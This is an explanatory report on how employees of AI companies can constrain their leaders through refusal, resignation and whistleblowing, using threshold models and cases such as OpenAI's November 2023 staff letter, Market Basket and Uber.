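# Employees as a check on the leaders of AI companies: refusal, resignation and whistleblowing

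## How employees can constrain the leaders of an AI company

Employees of an AI company can limit what its leaders do by declining tasks, resigning, publishing criticism or reporting misconduct to someone with authority over the company. A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, develop the most capable AI models, and few outsiders can observe what happens inside them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, being an employee gives a person no right under company law to a say in strategy. Employees' power to constrain leaders therefore comes from the work leaders need them to do and from what they know about the company.

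### Who holds formal control

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and can remove them at any time. As of April 2026 all but one of the foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board. Employees own shares in OpenAI but do not choose its directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

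Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, comes closest to giving staff a vote. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a trust of financially disinterested trustees that elects most of the board, and a single share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Other employees receive shares that vote only on "certain limited matters". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, staff can vote with the founders against the trust or withhold their votes, but nothing in his reading lets staff overrule the founders. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders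 remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems both the founders' share and the employees' shares for nothing.

### Why leaders depend on their staff

Leading AI labs can raise enormous sums to buy chips, but people who can turn those chips into a leading model are much scarcer. A company that has already committed to buying chips loses more when those people stop work, because it still has to pay for the chips. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the company's "incredible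 talent" with making its AI systems possible, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported.

Part of what these people know is tacit, meaning that they use it without having written it down. For example, engineers learn from training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. An engineer who has been through several can tell a harmless fluctuation in the error curve from the start of a failure, and remembers which fixes didn't work. A newcomer with the same degree has to learn this again, at great expense. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of a lab's advantage is tacit and how much anyone could learn from its code and documents. The tacit share may shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

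Leaders also depend on being able to recruit. When OpenAI started, it did not match the salaries of the largest technology companies and gave no stock options, but it still attracted researchers, some of them largely through its stated mission of building AI for everyone's benefit. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, said he had turned down "borderline crazy" offers of two to three times his market value. A company that recruits this way is in trouble if its staff stop believing in the mission. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, argued in late 2026 that the labs fear their staff might conclude that they are "the bad guys", which would hurt hiring and retention. Wiblin campaigns for more pressure on the labs, and his claim about their motives is his own inference. Today's labs, unlike the early OpenAI, also offer shares, so the pull of the mission may have weakened. But people who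 leave over the mission can do real commercial damage. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

Employees can also constrain leaders through the company's reputation with customers and regulators. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Customers and officials have almost no way to check such a promise, but an engineer who watched managers shorten a safety test can, so her account carries weight that an outside critic's does not.

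### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which asks what customers and members do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work.

Hirschman asked why the Nigerian railways kept performing badly even though their customers could switch to lorries. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the managers lost their loudest critics, while public money cushioned them against the lost fares. In his terms, exit (leaving) had weakened voice (complaining). The same can happen at an AI company if the employees most likely to object resign. A believable threat to resign makes a complaint stronger, but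 an employee who has resigned can no longer object from inside the company.

Employees who stay and object can also lose influence. Hirschman considered the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War and remained in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the resident dissenters, and could predict their objections and so discount them.

Employees of technology companies have repeatedly dissented in four ways, which fit into Hirschman's scheme according to whether the employee stays and who hears about the dissent.

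| | The person stays | The person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Refusal of a task, known only to managers; a confidential report to a director or regulator | Resignation without public reasons |
| Public | Open letter from current staff; refusal that colleagues announce together | Resignation with published reasons; disclosure to the press by a former employee |

Refusal here means openly declining a particular task or project while staying in the job. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. It can fall in any part of the table, because a whistleblower may stay or quit, and may go to a regulator in confidence or to a newspaper. Open letters also fall in more than one column when both current and former staff sign them.

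*Hirschman and Voice*, a later chapter on how studies of work use Hirschman's terms, cautions that power needs closer attention in employment than in a firm's relations with its customers. Most scholars accept that firms will generally try to follow their customers' changing preferences, but they agree much less on whether employers and staff can work as partners or will always be in conflict. The leaders of an AI company can dismiss an employee who objects, a power that firms don't have over their customers.

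### What the check requires

For any of these actions to change what leaders do, several things have to happen in order.

1. Staff see the conduct. Leaders can prevent this by keeping a project within a small team, or by acting outside the company altogether. Wiblin criticised Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal AI bill that, on his reading, would have made it extremely hard for governments to halt dangerous training, and he complained that the privacy made it very hard for insiders to object. Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and put the trouble down to communication.
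2. They judge it wrong. Much of what worries critics of the labs is a matter of degree, such as a shorter test or an earlier release, and leaders usually have a reason to offer. Two engineers with the same facts may well disagree.
3. They accept the cost, which can include the job, unsold shares, friendships at work and a lawsuit.
4. They coordinate, or one of them reaches someone with power to act. A single engineer can seldom stop a project by declining to work on it, since a manager can reassign the task. A single engineer with documents and a willing regulator might.
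5. The leaders lose more by persisting than by yielding. This depends on how many people object, how hard they are to replace and how much the leaders want the project. Twenty people who know how to run the training may count for more than several hundred who do not.

All five steps have to succeed, so the whole can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of success once the steps before it had succeeded, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 17% (0.7^5). Since one failure is enough to stop the process, leaders with something to hide would do best to concentrate on the first steps. If nobody sees the conduct, nobody has to be bought off or dismissed, and nobody writes a resignation letter that alerts the outside world.

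### Thresholds

Social scientists have modelled coordination more precisely than the other steps. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to join a strike, where the drawbacks of acting depend on how many others act. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person thinks the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks. A lone striker runs a high risk, so Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose visa depends on the job will usually wait for more colleagues to act than one who is already rich.

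Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with the first rioter, because nobody else will join just one person. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer would take the first for a mob of radicals and the second for respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them.

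In the example, let r(t) be the proportion of the group that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops at the first value it reaches where F(r) = r. In the altered crowd, both one rioter and 100 rioters satisfy that equation. Everyone in that crowd would riot if everyone else did, but because it starts with no rioters, it stops at one, and its members never learn that the others would join.

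The way an organiser collects signatures can affect how many people sign a petition. Suppose that in a department of 100 people, one would sign without waiting for anyone else, and the others would sign only if enough colleagues did, with the number they need ranging from two to 99. If the organiser passes round an open sheet, she gets one signature. If she collects signatures in confidence and promises to publish them only if all 100 people sign, she gets all 100 without changing anyone's opinion, because each person can count on 99 others. This method does require colleagues to trust the organiser, and it fails if management learns the names while the list is short.

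The number of employees who sign a petition is therefore a poor guide to how strongly they feel. If only one of 100 employees signs, the employer can't conclude that the other 99 are content. Even if all 100 sign, some may not feel strongly, since a person who would sign only after 99 others had done so would have stayed out in almost any other circumstances. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless their dismissed chief executive returned, as the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours recounted the following month. The size of that threat doesn't by itself show how many of them would have left alone.

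The average threshold is also a poor guide to whether a protest will spread. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve around a mean of 25, and varied only the spread. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, the riot stopped at about six people or fewer, but just above that value, nearly everyone joined. So staff who all share a moderate worry may stay quiet, while staff at another lab with the same average worry but a few more people willing to act early may revolt. Chance also matters, because when crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about half produced one rioter or none. Those crowds happened to lack anyone with a threshold of 0 or anyone with a threshold of 1.

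Real groups may not be this fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such accidents. In the altered crowd, for example, if one of the two people with threshold 2 riots on impulse, two people are rioting, so the other joins them and the rest follow in turn. A lab with a few impulsive employees may therefore be harder to keep quiet than Granovetter's arithmetic implies.

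His simplest version also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing, which is much more realistic in a public square than in a lab. Suppose twelve employees have told their managers they object to a project, and a colleague will join them once ten others have objected. If she knows of only four because of confidentiality rules and separate teams, she stays silent. Leaders can stop objections from spreading by keeping employees from learning who else has objected, without changing anyone's mind.

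Friendship can lead people to join when they otherwise would not, because people give more weight to those they know. Granovetter gives the example of a person who will join a riot once 50% of the crowd has, in a crowd where 48 of 100 people have joined. If 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the 48, and each friend counts double, the person perceives that 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, have joined, and so joins too. But when he added friendships to a simulation of the original crowd, in which all 100 people had joined without them, the cascade usually broke and the most common result was a single rioter.

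Exit, in Hirschman's sense, makes this worse for the staff of a lab. The people with the lowest thresholds are often the most ready to resign, and if they leave one by one, the remaining workforce has nearly the same average opinion but nobody who would act first.

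## The OpenAI letter of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Three days later nearly all of the company's employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated him. The threat made the board back down, and Altman returned two days later. Employees had also helped to bring about his dismissal, as a few senior people had privately taken complaints about him to the directors.

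### The complaints and the dismissal

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that venture capital firms had bought a share of the company's future profits but had no control over it. After three directors left in 2023, six remained: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four of them could remove the other two without notice.

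Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 for a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it hadn't seemed feasible while most of the directors were friendly with Altman. At the trial in May 2026, he added that he had discussed the idea "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, according to Reuters. When the outside directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

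Similar complaints went back further. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, had also compiled memos. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on his memos and Sutskever's for a *New Yorker* investigation and found in them "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

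Toner testified that an approach from Sutskever was a starting point for the dismissal. She said it had no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman rejected this account in court and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

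Toner and Sutskever each had a decision to defend. But Sutskever also had reasons to soften his account, because he still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers. He confirmed the memo anyway, but conceded that he had taken several of its accusations from Murati without checking them with the people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

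The board dismissed Altman on a video call at about noon in California on Friday 17 November and announced only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision a minute before the public. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers resigned too.

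### From the dismissal to the return

On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but the two sides missed their deadline for a deal. Sutskever recalled that the directors also spoke with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He opposed it, and the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles.

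On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive, and dozens of employees announced that they were leaving. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. Microsoft also promised to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

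The letter reached the directors on Monday 20 November. Its signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing" the company (Fortune, 2023). They demanded that the whole board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and threatened to leave for Microsoft otherwise. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal on Friday and was still a director.

News reports that day gave very different numbers of signatures, mostly because they were published at different times. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that the journalist Kara Swisher posted an early count of 505 out of 700 staff. Later reports put the workforce at about 770. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* gave a similar early count, over 500, but out of the larger workforce. McKay updated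 his total three times during the day in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. Every share in the table is based on a workforce of 770.

| Monday 20 November | Signatures | Share of staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early count | 505 | 66% | Engadget |
| 11:45 a.m. | over 650 | 84% | McKay |
| 2:11 p.m. | over 700 | 91% | McKay |
| 6:58 p.m. | over 737 | 96% | McKay |
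| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

Some outlets reported outdated counts of the letter's signatories. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave "at least 725".

The three remaining directors didn't give in at once. According to a person close to the talks cited by the Irish Times, they were ready to test whether employees would really quit. They never found out, because the two sides reached a deal and Altman returned on 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined it. The staff didn't get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs, and Altman accepted an outside investigation into his conduct.

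### Why so many signed, and why the board gave way

Microsoft's job offer explains the board's surrender better than the staff's anger does. Brockman and the three researchers had quit on Friday, two days before Microsoft offered anyone a job, but the offer meant that the other 700 had little to lose by carrying out their threat. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concluded that Nadella had "forced the board's hand" with the offer. Sutskever's testimony supports this explanation. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, reported that Sutskever said he accepted Altman's return after Microsoft had offered to hire all the staff and most of them had threatened to leave, because otherwise "the company would be destroyed".

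Microsoft also had leverage. OpenAI relied on it for computing power and had not yet received all the money Microsoft had committed. Fortune (2023) pointed out that weekend that it was unclear whether OpenAI could survive without Microsoft's support. Nadella said publicly that he would back Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft. The directors therefore risked losing their staff and perhaps their main supplier at the same time, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the staff's threat would have been enough alone.

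Employees also had money at stake in a tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff of a private company can sell shares to investors. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was leading the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times the $29 billion valuation in a similar sale in April. According to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023), the sale was due to close at the beginning of December, the buyers had not yet wired the money, and the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive went ahead with the purchase after he returned.

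If the share sale had been the main motive, employees with many shares to sell should have signed more readily than those with few. But 97% of employees signed, which leaves little room for such a difference, so recent hires with little to sell must have signed in large numbers too. Money could still have been a motive for them, since their future shares would also have lost value if OpenAI collapsed. Sutskever said he had not been worried about his own equity that weekend.

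The directors' silence gave the staff a reason to sign that had nothing to do with money. The signatories complained that despite "many requests for specific facts" the board had never provided written evidence, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. An internal memo had also ruled out "malfeasance" as the cause of the dismissal. Staff therefore knew that the board had fired the chief executive of a very successful company, that he had apparently done nothing illegal, and that the board would not explain its decision. On 21 November, Beltran (2023) wrote in *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* that the reason was still unknown.

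However, the board's silence can't explain every signature. Sutskever had written the 52-page case against Altman and Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, yet both signed the letter calling for his return. They probably knew the case better than any other employees, so a fuller explanation from the board would have told them nothing new, though it might have kept some engineers from signing.

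Some people signed under pressure. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was defending her own decision to remove him, but the fear would have been reasonable. By Monday several top executives had signed, so an employee who declined was refusing to join her own managers in supporting a man who might soon be in charge again.

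Many of the signatories surely wanted Altman back out of personal loyalty, which founders often inspire. The best evidence of this is what people did when they had something to lose. The four who resigned on Friday gave up their jobs before there was a petition to offer safety in numbers or a new employer to go to. The signatures of the several hundred who signed on Monday are much weaker evidence, because signing carried almost no risk and protected their shares, their teams and their standing with their managers. What former staff said or didn't say in the following months is also weak evidence, because until 2024 OpenAI's exit contracts gave people who left a strong financial reason not to criticise the company.

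### Who wrote the petition

Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, said on the Monday that she understood "one of the VC firms helped draft" the petition. She named neither the firm nor her source. This is a single second-hand remark, but it fits the other reporting. The investors could have lost everything they had put in if Altman stayed at Microsoft, and some were considering a lawsuit. They had no votes and could do little directly, but the staff could apply pressure that the investors could not.

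Others were organising besides the investors. The signatories wrote that OpenAI's leadership team had already suggested that the board resign. Altman has said that he was ready to accept his dismissal until others fought it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #16* that this was "not the picture" in the *New Yorker* investigation, which describes Altman going home and planning his return with a legal team, the communications adviser Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky.

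If a venture firm did help, people with a large financial interest and no formal say wrote part of a letter that the public attributed to employees. That would weaken the letter as evidence of what employees thought on their own. But 747 employees still signed it, and staff had been resigning since Friday. Outside help could explain how quickly a finished text appeared, and perhaps why it demanded a new board as well as Altman's return.

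### The signatures as a cascade

Granovetter's threshold model fits the day's numbers surprisingly well. With F(r) again standing for the share of people whose threshold is r or lower, treating each count in the table as one step gives:

- F(0.66) = 0.84
- F(0.84) = 0.91
- F(0.91) = 0.96
- F(0.96) = 0.97

Each step adds fewer people than the last, and the process settles near 97%, where F(r) roughly equals r. On this reading, up to 145 people waited to sign until they saw that about two-thirds of their colleagues had, and about 50 more waited until about five-sixths had.

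But the same numbers could arise if every employee had decided by Sunday night and signed after waking up and seeing the letter. The total would rise quickly, then level off as fewer people were left to sign. About 120 people had not signed at 11:45, about 70 at 2:11 and about 33 at 6:58, so roughly a fifth of those remaining signed in each hour of the first interval and a seventh in each hour of the second. That is not far from the steady rate expected if people were catching up with their messages. If signing did accelerate, as it would in a cascade, it must have done so before the count reached 505.

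Individual decisions are better evidence, and Sutskever's is the clearest. On Friday he wanted Altman gone. By Monday most of his colleagues were threatening to leave, and he signed the letter. He has said he did so because of what their leaving would do to the company. He could have signed without changing his opinion of Altman's honesty, because the number of people on the other side had grown. A threshold describes this kind of dependence on how many others have joined.

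His case also differs from that of Granovetter's rioters, who join late because the crowd makes it safer to act. At OpenAI, the growing number of signatures also made it riskier not to sign. When only 100 of 770 employees had signed, those who hadn't were an anonymous majority, but once 747 had signed, anyone with the letter and a staff directory could list the other 23. The last hundred signatures are therefore the least reliable evidence of what employees believed.

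The campaign's openness also mattered. Executives signed early, staff posted the same slogan on social media, and journalists published a running total. Employees therefore knew how many colleagues had joined and did not need to hide the letter from their managers.

### The review and the new board

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024 the board announced the investigation's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors were appointed. The wording does not exonerate him, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring it.

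Outsiders can't check how the investigators reached that conclusion. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* found that the investigation had produced no written report, and that Altman's allies had since filled the board. Altman recalled that new directors were briefed orally, but someone involved disputed this. But the investigators interviewed Sutskever, who said under oath that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, the directors who oversaw the investigation. Nadella welcomed the new board as a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

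### What the staff's victory shows

OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement, and that turned out to matter more. The staff had real leverage over the directors, even allowing for Microsoft's help.

The employees used their leverage to rescue the leader whom the board was trying to check, and it is hard to see them having as much leverage against him. Suppose that 700 employees had wanted Altman out and the board had backed him. Microsoft would have had little reason to offer them all jobs, investors would not have threatened to sue on their side, and executives loyal to Altman would not have signed first. The staff would still have had considerable power because they could stop work, but each of them would have risked more by doing so. The episode is good evidence of how strong employees are when their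 leader, their investors and a rich outside partner share their aim, but much weaker evidence of how strong they are when all three oppose them.

The insiders who had used the confidential route gained nothing by it. Their warning reached the only people with authority to act on it, and those people acted, but within a week Sutskever had disowned the result, and he, Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. He and Murati later left to found companies. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit, in which they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Goldman, 2025). Altman responded at the trial that OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity". Whoever is right, former employees can no longer threaten to stop work.

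Defenders of the staff can fairly reply that the board behaved badly and deserved to lose. It gave no reasons to the people whose livelihoods it had put at risk. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. When executives warned that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that its end would betray its mission, Toner answered, as Sutskever remembers it, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That may be a defensible reading of a nonprofit's duty, but employees who heard it could reasonably conclude that the directors didn't care what happened to them. And a workforce that accepted any unexplained order from four directors would not be much of a check on anyone. On this view, the employees acted as a check on the board.

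The reply works as a defence of the people who signed, since OpenAI's managers had asked for evidence and the directors had provided none in writing. But the letter doesn't show that staff can judge their leaders. Almost none of the signers had seen the 52 pages, so most would presumably have signed even if every accusation in those pages had been true.

It is harder to say whether the directors could have told employees more. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he believed that Altman would stop the discussions if he heard of them. Directors who prepare the staff for a dismissal risk warning the chief executive, but if they keep it secret, they must win the staff over afterwards, in a few days, against someone the staff already trust. OpenAI's directors could still have published part of the memo on the Friday afternoon, when Altman was out and they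 no longer needed to hide it from him. But that would have risked exposing Murati, whom they had just put in charge, as the source of most of the screenshots.

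## Why employees rally behind founders

Employees had fought for dismissed chief executives before OpenAI's staff did. Workers at Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, won theirs back in 2014, and more than a thousand Uber employees tried and failed to do so in 2017. Employees can become this loyal without anyone deceiving or threatening them, and the process begins before they apply for the job.

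### How a workforce becomes loyal

People who distrust a well-known founder mostly don't apply to work for him, while people who admire him may turn down better-paid jobs to do so, as some of OpenAI's first researchers did. So the staff start with a higher opinion of him than equally skilled people elsewhere have.

Employees who lose faith in a founder tend to leave sooner than those who don't, and even a modest difference in quit rates can shrink the share of doubters over time. Suppose that 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees doubt the founder. Each year 25% of the doubters and 10% of the others quit, and the lab replaces everyone who leaves with recruits of whom 15% are doubters. The doubters' share falls from 30% to about 25% after one year and 17% after three, and eventually settles near 7%, without anyone changing their mind or the founder dismissing anyone. Real doubters may stay longer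 than this example assumes, because they own unsold shares or think they can do more good inside.

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in September 2026 that AI companies are losing their worried employees and that the enthusiasts who remain will move faster without them. He gave no figures. He also said that most employees are worried, and if he is right, this sorting has not yet gone very far.

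Employees who stay for years often come to identify with the company and treat its successes and failures as their own. *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015) describes how Market Basket encouraged this more than most employers. Most of its managers had started there in high school, its store directors had served 34 years on average, and only 5% of full-time store staff left each year. According to Drexel LeBow, a business school that has also studied the company, applicants with business degrees had to start by pushing carts or bagging groceries like everyone else. The chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, once phoned an accounts supervisor to apologise for missing her mother's funeral.

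A leader like this also reaches the staff more easily than his critics do. Employees hear from him and his managers constantly, but may never have met a director. His critics may hold evidence that they are afraid to circulate, as Sutskever did at OpenAI.

Employees also have financial reasons to support a founder. At Market Basket, Demoulas decided the size of the bonuses that every employee received several times a year, and the company paid 15% to 20% of eligible employees' wages into a profit-sharing fund. Employees of AI labs hold shares, so they lose some of their own savings if investors lose confidence when a founder leaves.

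A workforce formed in this way will, like OpenAI's, press a board that threatens the founder more readily than it will press him.

### Misconduct on the company's behalf

Loyal employees may also do wrong for the company without being told to. Psychologists use the term unethical pro-organizational behavior for unethical acts that employees intend to benefit their employer. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, tested whether people who identify with their employer are more prone to it. In two field studies, the effect of identification depended on whether employees believed that one should repay good treatment. Those who identified strongly with the company and also held that belief were the most likely to act unethically for it. Such people would want to repay treatment like bonuses and a kind phone call from the chief executive.

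Umphress and Bingham suggested in a theoretical paper, *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, that loyal employees "neutralize" what they do, overlooking its moral content. For example, an engineer who cuts a safety test short to meet a launch date might think of it only as helping her team.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Researchers generally ask employees, or their supervisors, to rate the employees' conduct, and seldom observe misconduct themselves. Employees who answer questions about both their loyalty and their behaviour may also try to make their answers consistent. These surveys can't easily show whether the loyalty or the misconduct came first, since people who have bent the rules for an employer may become more attached to it to justify what they did. *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, a study of professional workers, questioned whether identification predicts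 such conduct at all. Even if it does, the studies concern what employees do themselves. It takes a further inference to conclude that the same loyalty would keep them from objecting to a leader's misconduct.

### Market Basket in 2014

Demoulas was the grandson of Market Basket's founders. His cousins' branch of the family owned 50.5% of the company and gained control of the board in 2013, when a relative who had voted with him changed sides. In June 2014 the board dismissed him, complaining that he had refused to give it information. He had told directors in 2009 that it was not his style "to come back to this board to request and ask for permission".

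Market Basket had 25,000 employees and no union. On 18 July most of its 200 head-office staff, 300 warehouse workers and 65 truck drivers walked out. They were at most about 2% of the workforce, but deliveries to the 71 stores stopped without them. Store staff picketed in their own time and urged customers to shop elsewhere. Customers did, and taped their receipts from rival supermarkets to Market Basket's windows. Within two weeks sales had fallen by more than 90%, and the company had let go all its part-time staff, who made up about 70% of store employees.

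The board dismissed eight managers it believed were the organisers. Its new chief executives set two deadlines for returning to work, which the strikers ignored, and held job fairs that few people attended. After six weeks the cousins agreed to sell their shares to Demoulas and his family for $1.6 billion, and he returned with full authority over operations.

The stoppage worked largely because a few hundred people held jobs the company could not fill quickly, and because customers joined in. One participant acknowledged in GBH's *A Look Back At The Family Feud That Nearly Ended Market Basket* (2014) that the protest could not have worked without the customers. A sale also suited the cousins, who had been trying to sell a stake since 2010. Owners determined to keep the company might have held out longer. The buyout left Market Basket, which had carried no debt, owing the whole $1.6 billion.

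Demoulas may have directed the protest himself. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster (2026) concluded that Demoulas had led it while preserving "plausible deniability". Laster relied partly on testimony that Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether the store managers would lock the doors if the other side of the family dismissed him. Demoulas denied any part in the walkout, and Laster was ruling on a later dispute, in which the events of 2014 were background.

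Even if Laster is right, Demoulas could not have made hundreds of people go six weeks without pay, and they had their own reasons to protest. The new board had already voted to distribute $300 million to shareholders, and employees feared that it would sell the company and that their pay and benefits would suffer. Not everyone agreed with the protest, and some employees who kept working reported harassment.

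### Uber in 2017

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in June 2017 after five shareholders demanded it (Jenkins, 2017, *‘Nobody Cares About Uber More’*). Uber had been through months of scandal. According to BGR's *Over 1,000 Uber Employees Want Travis Kalanick Back*, critics accused the company of ordering thousands of fake rides from its rival Lyft, an example of misconduct meant to help one's company.

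Within about a day, more than 1,000 Uber employees, nearly 10% of the staff, had asked the board to bring Travis Kalanick back "in an operational role", according to Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return*. One of Uber's investors sent a similar message, but Kalanick did not get his job back. The email inviting people to join said that "nobody is perfect" but called Kalanick critical to Uber's future success, as The Drive's *Uber Employees Start Petition to Reinstate Travis Kalanick* reported.

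Uber's petitioners kept working, so the board lost nothing by ignoring them. Riders did not boycott the company on Kalanick's behalf. The investors who had forced him out had no reason to change their minds, and Kalanick had already given in, saying he accepted their request so that Uber could get back to building "rather than be distracted with another fight". At Market Basket, by contrast, Demoulas was offering to buy out his opponents within a month of his dismissal.

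More employees than the 10% who signed may have wanted Kalanick back. The Drive described the form as anonymous, but Axios reported that people signed by logging in with their Uber credentials. An employee who knew that could reasonably worry about how the next chief executive would react to seeing her name on the list. At OpenAI, where the leaders had signed early and Altman was likely to return, the same worry pushed people towards signing.

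### Market Basket in 2025

Demoulas lost his job again eleven years later, and this time he did not get it back. By then his three sisters together owned 60% of the company and he owned 28%, according to NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026). The sisters wanted more say and gradually replaced his allies on the board with outside directors. He kept resisting oversight. At trial, he could not recall the earlier directors ever voting against something he wanted.

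In spring 2025 the outside directors heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. One director later admitted he had not checked these reports. On 28 May, before anyone had walked out, the directors suspended Demoulas, his lieutenants and several of his relatives. Two of the lieutenants, though barred from company property, visited more than 25 sites to seek support until the company obtained an injunction against them. The board dismissed Demoulas in September, and Laster upheld its decision in April 2026.

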